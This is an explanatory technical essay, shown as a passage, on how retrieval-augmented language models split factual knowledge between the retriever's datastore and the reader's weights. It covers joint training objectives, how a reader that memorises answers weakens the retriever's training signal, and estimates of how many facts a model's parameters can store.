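# Retriever versus reader: where retrieval-augmented language models should store knowledge

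## Retriever, reader and the two places a fact can be stored

A retrieval-augmented language model is a question-answering system with two parts. The retriever searches a large collection of text for passages relevant to a question, and the reader, a language model, writes an answer given the question and those passages. Researchers built such systems because a language model on its own keeps its facts in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Facts in weights are hard to update or trace to a source, as *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes, while anyone can inspect or replace a passage of text. REALM, published in 2020, was among the first systems to train a retriever together with a language model. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) popularized the approach and gave it the name most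 people now use, RAG.

A reader that receives passages still holds facts in its weights. A fact can therefore be stored in both the passages and the weights, and the two versions can conflict.

Suppose a developer trains a system in spring 2026 on a copy of Wikipedia from that time. One training question is "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", and the correct answer is Keir Starmer. On 20 July 2026, Andy Burnham replaces Starmer (the Prime Minister's Office published both speeches, *Keir Starmer's final speech as Prime Minister* (2026) and *Andy Burnham's first speech as Prime Minister* (2026)). In August the developer swaps in a fresh copy of Wikipedia without changing the weights. When somebody asks the question again, the answer in the text is Burnham, but the answer in the weights, if there is one, is still Starmer.

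### From question to answer

The datastore, also called the corpus or the index, is the searchable text outside the model. The developer cuts it into short passages before any question arrives. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. The retriever scores the passages against the question and returns the highest-scoring ones, usually between 5 and 100.

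BM25, the traditional scoring method, ranks a passage high if it contains the words of the question, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for passage length. A dense retriever compares learned vectors instead. One neural network turns every passage into a list of numbers (768 in Karpukhin and colleagues' system), another turns the question into a list of the same length, and the score is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The passage vectors don't depend on the question, so the developer can compute all 21 million in advance. Training moves a question's vector towards passages that answer it and away from passages that don't.

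Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The passage that answers it calls Sauron a villain but never uses the words "bad guy", so a word-matching system will have trouble finding it. A dense retriever can place "bad guy" and "villain" close together. A passage reporting that Burnham "now heads the British government" also has almost no words in common with a question about the UK's prime minister, even though they are close in meaning.

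The system then joins the question and the passages into one input for the reader, which writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some readers are extractive, meaning they can only copy a stretch of a passage. Most of the systems relevant here have generative readers, which can write any name whether or not a passage contains it. Lewis and colleagues tested a generative reader with 400 million parameters on Natural Questions, a standard set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the reader still got 11.8% of the questions right, while an extractive reader would have scored zero. Some of that 11.8% may not be pure recall, because a passage can hint at an answer without stating it.

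Zhang, Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization in Open-Domain Question Answering by Mitigating Context Memorization*, write the whole process as one formula:

p(y | x, Z) = Σ_{C ⊂ Z} p(C | x) · p(y | C, x)

Here x is the question, Z is the whole datastore, C is a set of passages from it, and y is a possible answer. The retriever's term, p(C | x), is the probability of fetching the set C for the question x. The reader's term, p(y | C, x), is the probability of writing y after seeing x and C. The Σ means adding up the product of the two over every set C that the retriever might return. The left-hand side is the resulting probability that the whole system answers y.

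In practice, Lewis and colleagues sum over only the few highest-scoring passages instead of every subset of the 21 million. They turn scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each dot product, so a passage with a higher score gets a larger share of the probability.

In the formula, "Andy Burnham" appears in the text of C, while "Keir Starmer" comes from the reader's term, p(y | C, x), which depends on the reader's weights as well as on the passages. Updating the datastore may therefore not be enough, because the reader can have the right passage in its input and still put some probability on the old name.

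Lewis and colleagues ran a test very close to the prime minister example. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, asked "Who is {position}?" for each, and swapped the Wikipedia index while leaving the model unchanged. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. Accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the 2018 index, and to 4% for the 2018 leaders with the 2016 index. The reader's answers therefore mostly followed its passages. The 12% could reflect either the model's parameters or the passages, since the 2018 Wikipedia still has plenty of text about former leaders.

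### Scoring the parts separately

The simplest way to test what a model's weights store is to remove the retrieved passages. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) calls this closed-book question answering: the model sees only the question and must answer from parametric knowledge, the facts it can produce from its weights. Zhang and colleagues report that Atlas-XL, a retrieval-augmented model with about 3 billion parameters, answers 30.2% of Natural Questions correctly closed-book and 58.8% with Wikipedia from 2017. These scores don't show that about half of the open-book answers come from memory, because the closed-book version was trained without a retriever and could only memorise. A reader trained with passages may memorise more or less than that.

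"Correctly" here means exact match (EM), the share of answers identical to a reference answer after light cleaning. The usual cleaning, which *BOS Summary* (2026) describes, is to lowercase everything, drop punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapse repeated spaces. If a question has several reference answers, matching any one is enough. EM is strict, so "Prime Minister Andy Burnham" scores zero against the reference "Andy Burnham".

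Token F1 gives partial credit for tokens that the answer and the reference share. Precision P is the number of shared tokens divided by the length of the answer, recall R is the number of shared tokens divided by the length of the reference, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the reference is "Andy Burnham", the answer "Prime Minister Andy Burnham" has P = 2/4 and R = 2/2, so its F1 is 0.67. "Andy Murray" gets 0.5, even though it names the wrong person. In *SQuAD* (2016), the reading-comprehension dataset whose scoring rules later work adopted, human answers scored 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1, losing points mostly because people disagreed about which inessential words to include.

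Recall@k measures the retriever alone. It is the share of questions for which at least one of the top k passages contains the answer (Karpukhin and colleagues call it top-k retrieval accuracy). On Natural Questions, their dense retriever reached 78.4% at k = 20, against 59.1% for BM25, and 85.4% at k = 100. Recall@k only checks whether the answer string appears, so an old passage about Andy Burnham as mayor of Greater Manchester would count as a hit for the prime minister question. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched a large web corpus for the answers to Natural Questions and retrieved a document containing the answer string for 73.9% of the questions. A language model that read the matches confirmed the answer for only 66.2% of the questions, so about one apparent hit in ten was a coincidence.

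### Two routes to a right answer

Many of these systems train the retriever and the reader together, and the only training signal is whether the final answer is right. Zhang and colleagues point out that the retriever can improve the answers by getting better at fetching relevant passages, or the reader can do so by memorising the facts.

Some invented numbers show why the training signal doesn't distinguish between these. Say that before July the retriever finds a passage naming the prime minister 60% of the time, and the reader answers "Starmer" with probability 0.9 when it has such a passage and 0.1 when it doesn't. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Training could improve the retriever until it finds the passage 90% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Or it could leave the retriever unchanged and raise the reader's probability of answering "Starmer" without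 such a passage to 0.7, which also gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82.

After the August update, the system with the better retriever outputs "Burnham" with probability 0.81, while the one with the memorising reader outputs "Burnham" with probability 0.54 and "Starmer" with probability 0.28. This comparison favours the memorising reader, because it assumes that the reader follows a new passage whenever it gets one.

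Zhang and colleagues argue that relying on the retriever generalises better, and that readers in practice memorise too much. Their remedy, Corpus-Invariant Tuning, penalises the reader for memorising the retrieved text. The argument is plausible but needs testing, and there are at least two reasons to doubt that it holds everywhere.

A dense retriever is also trained, so it too can fail on unfamiliar material. Karpukhin and colleagues trained a single retriever on four question sets, excluding SQuAD, and then tested it on SQuAD. Its recall@20 was 51.6%, well below BM25's 68.8%. SQuAD favours word matching, since its annotators wrote their questions while looking at the passage. But a dense retriever trained on SQuAD reached 63.2%, so a good part of the shortfall seems to come from unfamiliarity.

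Memory can also help a reader answer questions from a passage. Gu and colleagues gave models a passage containing the answer and found that they still did better on questions whose answers had appeared in their pretraining data. This isn't conclusive, because the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, but it suggests that a reader with an empty memory would not be ideal.

Whether a system "generalises" also depends on what has changed between training and use. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift, and three kinds matter here. In the first, only the questions are new. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) separates out the test questions whose answers never occurred in the training set. In the second, the questions stay the same and the corpus changes, as with the prime minister, or when Zhang and colleagues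 train a model with the Wikipedia of 2017 and test it with that of 2018. In the third, the whole domain changes, as when Zhang and colleagues take a model trained on general questions over Wikipedia and give it biomedical questions over PubMed, a database of medical research. Memorised answers are clearly a liability when a fact has changed, but it is less clear that they do any harm when the facts are merely unfamiliar.

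### What plays the two parts in 2026

Today the reader is usually a large chat model and the retriever is a search tool, with the web as the datastore. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to the software directory TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), the model's knowledge stops in June 2026, a month before Burnham took office, so without a search it would have to answer the prime minister question from out-of-date weights. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes live web access as the way past that cutoff. The roles of retriever and reader are less separate than in 2020, because these models can act as search agents that decide when to search and what to search for. Newer versions of the tool also let the model write code that filters the results before it reads them.

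Yet most of the experiments that separate the two routes use older and much smaller systems, mainly because researchers have more access to them. If a chat model names the right person, an outsider usually can't tell whether the name came from the weights, because the pretraining data is, in Gu and colleagues' phrase, a "black box". An outsider also can't retrain the model with a different retriever, or with a penalty on memorising, and compare the results. All of this is feasible with a small open model. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned readers of 60 million to 11 billion parameters. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) even trains models on anonymised text so that they learn hardly any facts. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way scores 3.8% closed-book, against 40.3% for its ordinary counterpart.

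One drawback of small models is that some are too small to show the effect at all. Gu and colleagues worked with nanochat, a family of models whose pretraining data is fully public. On Natural Questions items whose answers appear in that data, the versions with 2.2 billion parameters got about 25% right closed-book and about 50% right with a passage containing the answer. The versions with 561 million parameters could barely do either, scoring under 1% closed-book and under 3% with the passage.

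## How training on final answers divides the work

Joint training has no labels for which passage is the right one, so the retriever learns from the reader's probabilities. When the reader gives the correct answer a higher probability with passage A than with passage B, training raises the retriever's score for A and lowers its score for B. If the reader has memorised the answer, it does almost equally well with any passage, so the retriever learns almost nothing.

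### Learning to retrieve without labelled passages

Labelling passages takes a lot of work, because for every question somebody has to read the candidates and mark the ones that answer it. A common shortcut is to count every passage that contains the answer as a good one, but this can mislabel passages. *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) gives the example of the question "where was Ada Lovelace born?" The answer is London, so a sentence reporting that she died in London would count as a good passage. Joint training instead scores a passage by how probable the right answer becomes when the reader has it. This doesn't remove the problem entirely, since a reader may well copy "London" from the sentence about her death. But joint training needs only questions and answers, and it also works for tasks like fact-checking, where the answer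 is a verdict that no passage states.

Guu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *REALM*, did most of their training without any questions at all. They hid words in ordinary text and had the retriever and reader fill the gaps together. In "The ___ is the currency of the United Kingdom", the sentence with the gap serves as the question x, and "pound" serves as the answer y. The retriever picks a handful of candidates from about 13 million Wikipedia passages, and the reader predicts the hidden word from each passage separately. Training raises the logarithm of

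p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

This is the formula from the previous section with a single passage z in place of the set C. It is called the marginal likelihood because it adds up ("marginalises over") all the passages that might have supplied the answer. After this pretraining, Guu and colleagues fine-tuned REALM on real questions, with an extractive reader.

RAG uses the same sum with a generative reader, and Lewis and colleagues retrieved 5 or 10 passages per question during training. RAG-Sequence calculates the probability of the whole answer given each passage, then sums over the passages. RAG-Token sums at every token, so different passages can supply different words. Lewis and colleagues skipped the gap-filling stage and started from Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever, already trained on labelled passages. Joint training needs no passage labels, but RAG benefits from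 the ones used to train that retriever.

In both systems, the precomputed passage vectors go out of date whenever training changes the network that produces them. Guu and colleagues recomputed all the vectors in the background about every 500 training steps. When they did this thirty times less often, recall@5 after pretraining fell from 38.5% to 15.1%. Lewis and colleagues avoided this recomputation by freezing the passage network and training only the network that turns questions into vectors.

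### The signal each passage receives

Let s_z be the score of passage z, so that p(z | x) = exp(s_z) / Σ exp(s_z′). We can work out in three steps how a small rise in s_z changes the objective.

1. Passage z becomes more probable, at the rate p(z | x) · (1 − p(z | x)). Every other passage z′ becomes less probable, at the rate p(z | x) · p(z′ | x), because the probabilities have to add up to 1.
2. Multiplying each of these changes by the reader's probability of the right answer with that passage, and adding them up, gives the change in p(y | x). It comes to p(z | x) · [p(y | x, z) − p(y | x)].
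3. The objective is the logarithm of p(y | x), so its change is this amount divided by p(y | x):

∂ log p(y | x) / ∂s_z = p(z | x) · [p(y | x, z) / p(y | x) − 1]

Guu and colleagues give this result. The fraction compares how well the reader does with passage z to how well it does on average across the retrieved passages. Training raises z's score if z is better than average and lowers it if z is worse. Passages outside the top few get no signal, because the step that selects the top few isn't differentiable, as Basu, Rawat and Zaheer (2024) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-dependent Retrieval-Augmented Models*.

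In one extreme case, training on final answers is equivalent to training the retriever on labelled passages. Suppose the reader depends so completely on the text that it is certain of the answer with one passage and has no chance with any other. Guu and colleagues show that the retriever's gradient then equals the one from ordinary supervised training with that passage as the label, even though nobody labelled it.

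One example in the REALM paper comes close. The model must fill in the word "Fermat" in a sentence saying that an equilateral triangle is easy to construct with a straightedge and compass because 3 is a ___ prime. BERT, a language model without retrieval, gives "Fermat" a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. REALM's reader gives it a probability of 1.0 with a passage about the Fermat prime 257, and the average over the retrieved passages is 0.129. The bracket in the formula is then 1/0.129 − 1, or about 6.8, which pushes the retriever strongly towards that passage.

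Suppose someone asked the prime minister question in spring 2026, when the right answer was Keir Starmer, and the retriever returned two passages, giving each a probability of 0.5. Passage A names Starmer as prime minister, and passage B describes the architecture of 10 Downing Street.

A reader that relies on the retrieved text might answer "Starmer" with probability 0.8 given A and 0.1 given B. The average is 0.45, so the signal for A is 0.5 × (0.8/0.45 − 1) = 0.39, and the signal for B is −0.39. The update moves the question's vector towards A's vector and away from B's.

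A reader that has memorised the answer might give it a probability of 0.9 with passage A and 0.88 with passage B. The average is 0.89, so the signal for A is 0.5 × (0.9/0.89 − 1) = 0.006, about seventy times weaker than before. Training therefore barely raises the retriever's score for A, even though the passage is just as relevant.

These probabilities are invented, so the calculation shows how the objective behaves, not how often real readers end up in this state. It does give a mechanism for Zhang and colleagues' claim that memorising makes the reader depend less on the retriever choosing relevant passages. Lewis and colleagues saw something similar in a trained model. They had RAG-Token write a quiz clue about Hemingway from five passages and tracked how much each passage contributed to each word. The passage mentioning *The Sun Also Rises* dominated as the model wrote "Sun", but after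 the first word of the title the contributions evened out. BART, the reader's base model, could complete the title from its first words without any passages, so the weights were enough to finish it and the passages no longer mattered.

The effect has limits. It applies to each question separately, and because a single network produces all the question vectors, questions the reader hasn't memorised still improve the retriever. A misleading passage can also preserve the training signal. If passage B named a different politician and lowered the reader's probability of the correct answer from 0.88 to 0.5, the signal for A would be 0.14.

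A weak signal can also mean that the retriever already works well. If the retriever gives A a probability of 0.99, the signal is only about 0.009 even for the reader that needs the text, because the retriever has little left to learn. A developer who sees the retriever's updates shrink can't tell from that alone whether the retriever has succeeded or the reader has memorised the answers.

### Averaging the loss instead

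Basu and colleagues propose a slightly different objective. Marginal likelihood averages the reader's probabilities and then takes the logarithm. Their expected loss takes the logarithm for each passage first and then averages:

Σ_z p(z | x) · [−log p(y | x, z)]

The same derivation gives the signal for a passage's score, this time as a push to lower the loss:

p(z | x) · [log p(y | x, z) − Σ_z′ p(z′ | x) · log p(y | x, z′)]

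With the two passages above, passage A gets a signal of 0.52 from the reader that needs the text and 0.006 from the memorising reader. Changing the objective therefore doesn't fix the weak training signal that the retriever gets from a memorising reader.

The choice of objective changes what the reader learns. Marginal likelihood weights each passage in the reader's update by how likely it is to have supplied the right answer. For the reader that needs the text, the weights are 0.89 for A and 0.11 for B. Expected loss uses the retriever's probabilities instead, which are 0.5 each. It therefore puts much more weight on getting "Starmer" out of a passage about architecture, which the reader can only do from memory. By this derivation, expected loss should encourage more memorising, at least while the retriever is still poor, though the formula doesn't give the size of the difference in a trained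 system.

### Reading all the passages together

A reader that sees one passage at a time can't combine evidence from several. Izacard and Grave (2020), in *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering*, addressed this with a design called Fusion-in-Decoder. The reader's encoder processes the question with each passage separately, then its decoder writes the answer while attending to all the encoded passages at once. With separate encoding, computation grows in proportion to the number of passages, rather than with the square of that number as it would for one long input, so they could use 100 passages per question.

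The retriever stayed fixed in that paper, and training it with this reader isn't straightforward. The reader now produces one probability for the whole set of passages, so there is no separate p(y | x, z) for each passage to use in the gradient. Later work found several substitutes for that term.

One training signal for the retriever is the reader's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. In their distillation paper, Izacard and Grave averaged these weights over each passage and trained the retriever to reproduce the resulting ranking. They first checked that attention tracks how useful a passage is to the reader. Cutting the input from 100 passages to the retriever's own top 10 lowered exact match from 48.2% to 42.9%, but keeping the 10 passages with the most attention lowered it only to 46.8%. It's harder to tell how memorising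 affects this signal, because attention isn't a probability of the answer. A reader could attend heavily to a passage that makes no difference to what it writes.

Sachan, Reddy and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Training of Multi-Document Reader and Retriever*, recover the missing probabilities more directly. Their method, EMDR², maximises a sum of two terms:

log p(y | x, z₁…z_K) + log Σ_k p(z_k | x) · p(y | x, z_k)

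The left term trains the reader on all K passages together, which is how it will be used. In the right term, the same reader processes one passage at a time, and a stop-gradient prevents this term from changing the reader's weights, so it trains only the retriever. This term is REALM's objective, so the retriever's training signal has the same form and weakness as in REALM.

EMDR² also provides good evidence that labels are unnecessary. On Natural Questions, a retriever trained without labelled passages started at a recall@50 of 66.4%, and one trained with them started at 82.3%. After joint training, both reached 86.3%.

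*Atlas* (Izacard, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) combined these ideas in a larger system. It has a dense retriever and a Fusion-in-Decoder reader of up to 11 billion parameters, trained together on text with hidden words before training on any specific task. The retriever gives the reader 20 passages at a time from a datastore of Wikipedia and web pages.

When Izacard and colleagues compared joint pretraining with pretraining around a fixed retriever, joint training clearly improved gap-filling. The advantage almost disappeared after they fine-tuned the models on 1,024 examples per task. They concluded that pretraining mostly benefits the reader, which learns to use and combine what the passages contain. This complicates the choice between a better retriever and a reader that memorises facts, because a reader can also improve by making better use of the passages.

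### Training the retriever towards indifference

For Atlas, Izacard and colleagues settled on an objective called perplexity distillation. The reader tries each passage on its own, and its probabilities of the right answer, rescaled to add up to 1, become a target:

target(z) = p(y | x, z) / Σ_z′ p(y | x, z′)

Training then moves the retriever's probabilities towards this target by minimising the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The signal for each passage z is target(z) − p(z | x).

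Under perplexity distillation, the retriever's target is 0.89 for A and 0.11 for B when the reader needs the text, and 0.506 and 0.494 when the reader has memorised the answer. If the retriever starts at 0.5 for each passage, the training signals are the same as under marginal likelihood. They differ once the retriever has learned to prefer one passage. If it already gives A a probability of 0.8 and the reader then memorises the answer, marginal likelihood leaves that probability roughly unchanged, but perplexity distillation pulls it back towards 0.506.

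| Objective | Reader needs the text, retriever at 50/50 | Reader has memorised, retriever at 50/50 | Reader has memorised, retriever at 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood (REALM, RAG, EMDR²) | 0.39 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Expected loss | 0.52 | 0.006 | 0.004 |
| Perplexity distillation (Atlas) | 0.39 | 0.006 | −0.29 |

The table shows the signal for passage A, calculated from the published objectives using the invented probabilities above. A positive number raises A's score, and a negative one lowers it. In the bottom right cell, training undoes what the retriever has learned.

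Izacard and colleagues warn that the reader's probabilities may vary little from passage to passage, especially when the output is long, which makes the target too flat. They include a temperature setting that exaggerates the differences. A temperature of 0.1, for example, would change the memorising reader's target from 0.506 to 0.56, but it would exaggerate random differences just as much.

They also tried measuring how much worse the reader does when one passage is removed from the set. That target flattens in the same way, because removing any one passage doesn't hurt a reader that can answer from its own parameters.

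In one experiment, Sachan and colleagues deliberately used a training objective that is highest when all passages have equal scores. Exact match on Natural Questions fell to 14.1%, from 50.4% with EMDR². That is far more extreme than anything a partly memorising reader would cause, but it confirms that a retriever that scores all passages alike can ruin the whole system.

In the other experiment, Sachan and colleagues used a target of the same form as perplexity distillation. It came close to EMDR² on two datasets and diverged on the third, WebQuestions. They leave the cause open. One guess is that the reader could have memorised the answers quickly and flattened the target, because WebQuestions has only about 3,400 training questions, against 79,000 in Natural Questions. Izacard and colleagues chose perplexity distillation partly because it was more stable in their experiments than EMDR²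 or attention.

### When the retriever starts out weak

What the reader stores also depends on what the retriever finds. Suppose that early in training neither retrieved passage mentions Starmer, and the reader gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 with either passage. The signal for both passages is then zero. The reader can still lower the loss, but only by linking the question to "Starmer" in its weights. If the retriever later happens to find passage A, the reader may already have stored the answer, in which case the signal is back to 0.006.

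Guu and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" of this kind, in which the reader learns to ignore irrelevant passages, so the retriever gets no meaningful gradient and can't improve. Lewis and colleagues saw a similar failure when they tried RAG on story generation. The retriever began to return the same passages for every input, the reader learned to ignore them, and the system did no better than BART alone. They suggest that this happened because stories require less factual knowledge, or because long outputs give the retriever less informative gradients.

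A retriever that starts out weak can still improve substantially. Izacard and Grave began one attention-distillation run with passages from an untrained BERT retriever, whose recall@20 on Natural Questions was 4.8%. After three rounds of retraining the reader and retriever in turn, recall@20 was 67.8%, compared with 80.0% in a run that began with BM25 passages. According to *Unveiling the Magic* (2024), only one earlier study had examined how the reader and retriever affect each other in this kind of training. That study noted that an imperfect retriever can make the reader worse, but included no quantitative analysis.

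Guu and colleagues used four remedies, and most later systems adopted some of them.

They gave the retriever a warm start, so that it returned relevant passages from the first step. They did this by training it on the Inverse Cloze Task, which is to find the passage that a given sentence came from and requires no labels. This prevents the cycle, because the reader never has a long period in which the passages are useless. Sachan and colleagues call such a start essential, and Atlas also begins with a retriever pretrained on unlabelled text.

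Guu and colleagues chose to hide names and dates, such as "United Kingdom" or "July 1969", because a passage can help the reader fill those gaps. They call these salient spans. If the hidden word were "of", the reader could fill the gap from grammar alone, and no passage would help more than any other. Recall@5 after pretraining was 38.5% with salient spans and 24.2% with randomly chosen tokens.

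Some names and dates can be predicted without a lookup, so REALM adds an empty passage to the candidates. Without it, small accidental differences would raise the scores of irrelevant passages. With it, training can raise the empty passage's score instead. Lewis and colleagues tried three versions of this in RAG and found no improvement. On one dataset, RAG had already learned to return the same set of passages whenever retrieval was unlikely to help, which seems to have served the same purpose.

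The last remedy prevents trivial retrievals. If the sentence with the gap comes from Wikipedia and Wikipedia is also the datastore, the retriever can fetch the original sentence with the missing word still in it. That passage would get a very large positive signal, teaching the retriever to look for exact copies instead of related facts. Guu and colleagues excluded the source passage for this reason, and so did Izacard and colleagues.

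The empty passage also lets researchers measure how much a real passage helps, by comparing the log-probability of the right answer with and without it. Guu and colleagues found that this difference grew steadily during pretraining, so REALM's reader was gaining more from its passages over time. But none of the four remedies penalises memorising. When Guu and colleagues gave REALM a newer copy of Wikipedia and had it complete "___ is the prime minister of United Kingdom", it answered "Thatcher" with both the old copy and the new one. They suspect this is because her name appears very often in Wikipedia.

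### Which part still learns in newer systems

Joint training is now one option among several. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) divides earlier work into retrievers trained jointly with the language model and retrievers trained separately. Its system, R3, trains only the retriever and leaves the reader frozen. Developers who build on a commercial search engine can't train it, as Zhou and Chen note, so they can train only the reader. These examples don't establish which arrangement is most common in 2026, but they show that developers no longer need to train both parts to adapt a system.

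R3 still uses the reader's answers to train the retriever. Before training, Zhou and Chen retrieve 100 passages for each question, have the reader answer from each one, and separate the passages that led to a right answer from those that led to a wrong one. During training, the retriever finds new passages, and R3 measures the probability that the reader gives to the right answer with each. A new passage counts as good if this probability is higher than with every earlier passage that led to a wrong answer, and as bad if it is lower than with every earlier passage that led to a right one. R3 discards the rest and trains the retriever to score good passages above bad ones.

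Freezing the reader stops it from memorising the training answers, but doesn't remove the knowledge already stored in it. If the reader answers a question correctly with each of the 100 passages, there are no bad passages to compare, so Zhou and Chen drop the question from training. In joint training, the question would stay in and contribute almost no training signal or, with perplexity distillation, would push the retriever to score the passages about equally.

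## Storing facts in the reader's weights

Without a retriever, the reader's weights must hold every fact that users might ask about. The weights have limited capacity, and the model is slow to learn facts that rarely appear in the training text. Even when a fact is in the weights, the model may fail to produce it when asked. Newer training methods can overcome some of these problems, and a few now match or beat retrieval on small collections of documents.

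### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented people, so that they knew exactly how much information there was to learn. They picked each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer at random from fixed lists, and turned the results into short biographies. A random choice among n options carries log₂ n bits of information, so a birth city from a list of 200 takes 7.6 bits. A whole person, leaving aside the name, takes

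log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits

They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on these biographies. They used the probabilities a model gave to the correct names and values to calculate how many bits it must have stored. They ignored the other words, since learning a biography's stock phrases doesn't teach a model any facts about the person. When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, largely regardless of their depth and width. With 100 appearances, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

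Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on random sequences of tokens, which left nothing to learn except the sequences themselves. A sequence of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048 contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives that sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, then 100 bits are enough to specify it with the model's help, so the model has stored the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up the stored bits across each dataset, increased the dataset size until the total stopped rising, and took the highest total as the model's capacity.

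Allen-Zhu and Li's figure is probably lower because they count only facts, while their models also had to learn how the sentences are worded. The constant clearly depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and obtained only about 0.8 bits per parameter.

The table applies these figures to a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Invented biographies that would fit |
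|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 605 million |
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 336 million |
| Biographies, 100 appearances (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 168 million |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | 0.8 | 134 million |
| Biographies, weights compressed to 4 bits each after training (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 0.7 | 118 million |

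Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, at 2 bits per parameter, and that this is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The capacity figure is an extrapolation from much smaller models and assumes that the model has nothing else to store.

Models trained on real data store far fewer facts than this. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven eighths of the training tokens useless, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Our 8-billion-parameter model would then hold facts about only about 8 million people instead of 168 million. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, capacity fell by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

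Among the models people use, larger ones still recall more facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity and tested 93 open models on them, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The logarithm of the parameter count explained 91% of the variation in accuracy. Newer models didn't do significantly better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. Li argues that better training can compress a skill into fewer parameters, but not a fact like the year a university was founded, because it can't be inferred from anything else.

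Because the relationship is logarithmic, each doubling of a model's size adds roughly the same few percentage points of accuracy, so each gain requires more extra parameters than the last. Kandpal and colleagues reported this pattern for rare facts in 2023. Li attributes it to how often facts appear in web text. A model stores facts down to some level of rarity, and a larger model stores rarer ones, but very many facts appear only a few times each.

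### Why a lookup avoids the limit

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems comparing storing facts in weights with looking them up. ICLR 2026 lists the paper under a new title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

The first theorem covers a model that must answer from its weights. Let |N| be the number of people and |V_a| the number of values that attribute a can take. If the model has P parameters of b bits each, and some setting of them can store any possible combination of values, then

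P ≥ (|N| / b) · Σ_a log₂ |V_a|

The proof is a counting argument. P parameters of b bits each have at most 2^(bP) different settings. Each setting gives one answer to each question, so different sets of facts need different settings. The number of possible sets of facts is the product of all the |V_a|, raised to the power |N|. There must be at least as many settings as sets of facts, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

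Houliston and colleagues then trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Each person had a birthplace (7 possible values), birth date (16,800), address (213) and occupation (100), which together hold 31.2 bits. With 16-bit parameters, the theorem requires only about 2 parameters per person, but the models needed about 33 to recall 95% of the facts. That is just under 1 bit per parameter, in line with the lower of Allen-Zhu and Li's two figures.

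The second theorem covers a model that can query a database. A transformer with at most eight layers can then answer questions about any number of people. Its size depends on how many attributes there are, and doesn't depend on the number of names or values. The construction has four steps:

1. The model identifies which attribute the question asks about.
2. It writes the start of a query for that attribute, such as "FIND birth_date FOR".
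3. It copies the name from the question into the query.
4. When the database returns a value, it copies the value into the answer.

None of these steps requires the model to have seen the person before. But a model with a database may not learn to use it this way. In Houliston and colleagues' experiments, models trained on fewer than about 1,000 facts memorised them and failed when given a database of new people. Above that number, models learned to write proper queries, and the number of parameters they needed stopped growing as the number of facts increased.

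Both theorems make assumptions that real systems don't meet. The first assumes that the facts are independent, so that knowing one doesn't help predict another. When Houliston and colleagues made members of the same family share birthplaces, addresses and occupations, the models needed fewer parameters per fact. The total still grows in proportion to the number of effectively independent facts.

The second theorem assumes questions with fixed wording and a database that returns the right value for every correct query. It proves that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training will find them. For retrieval from ordinary text, the assumption of a perfect database matters most. Karpukhin and colleagues' dense retriever failed to put the answer in its top 20 passages for more than a fifth of the questions in Natural Questions. A lookup removes the limit on how many facts the system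 can hold, but the quality of the retriever then limits the system's accuracy.

### Stored but not recalled

When a model gives a wrong answer closed-book, it has often learned the fact, though people usually assume it hasn't. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions about each fact.

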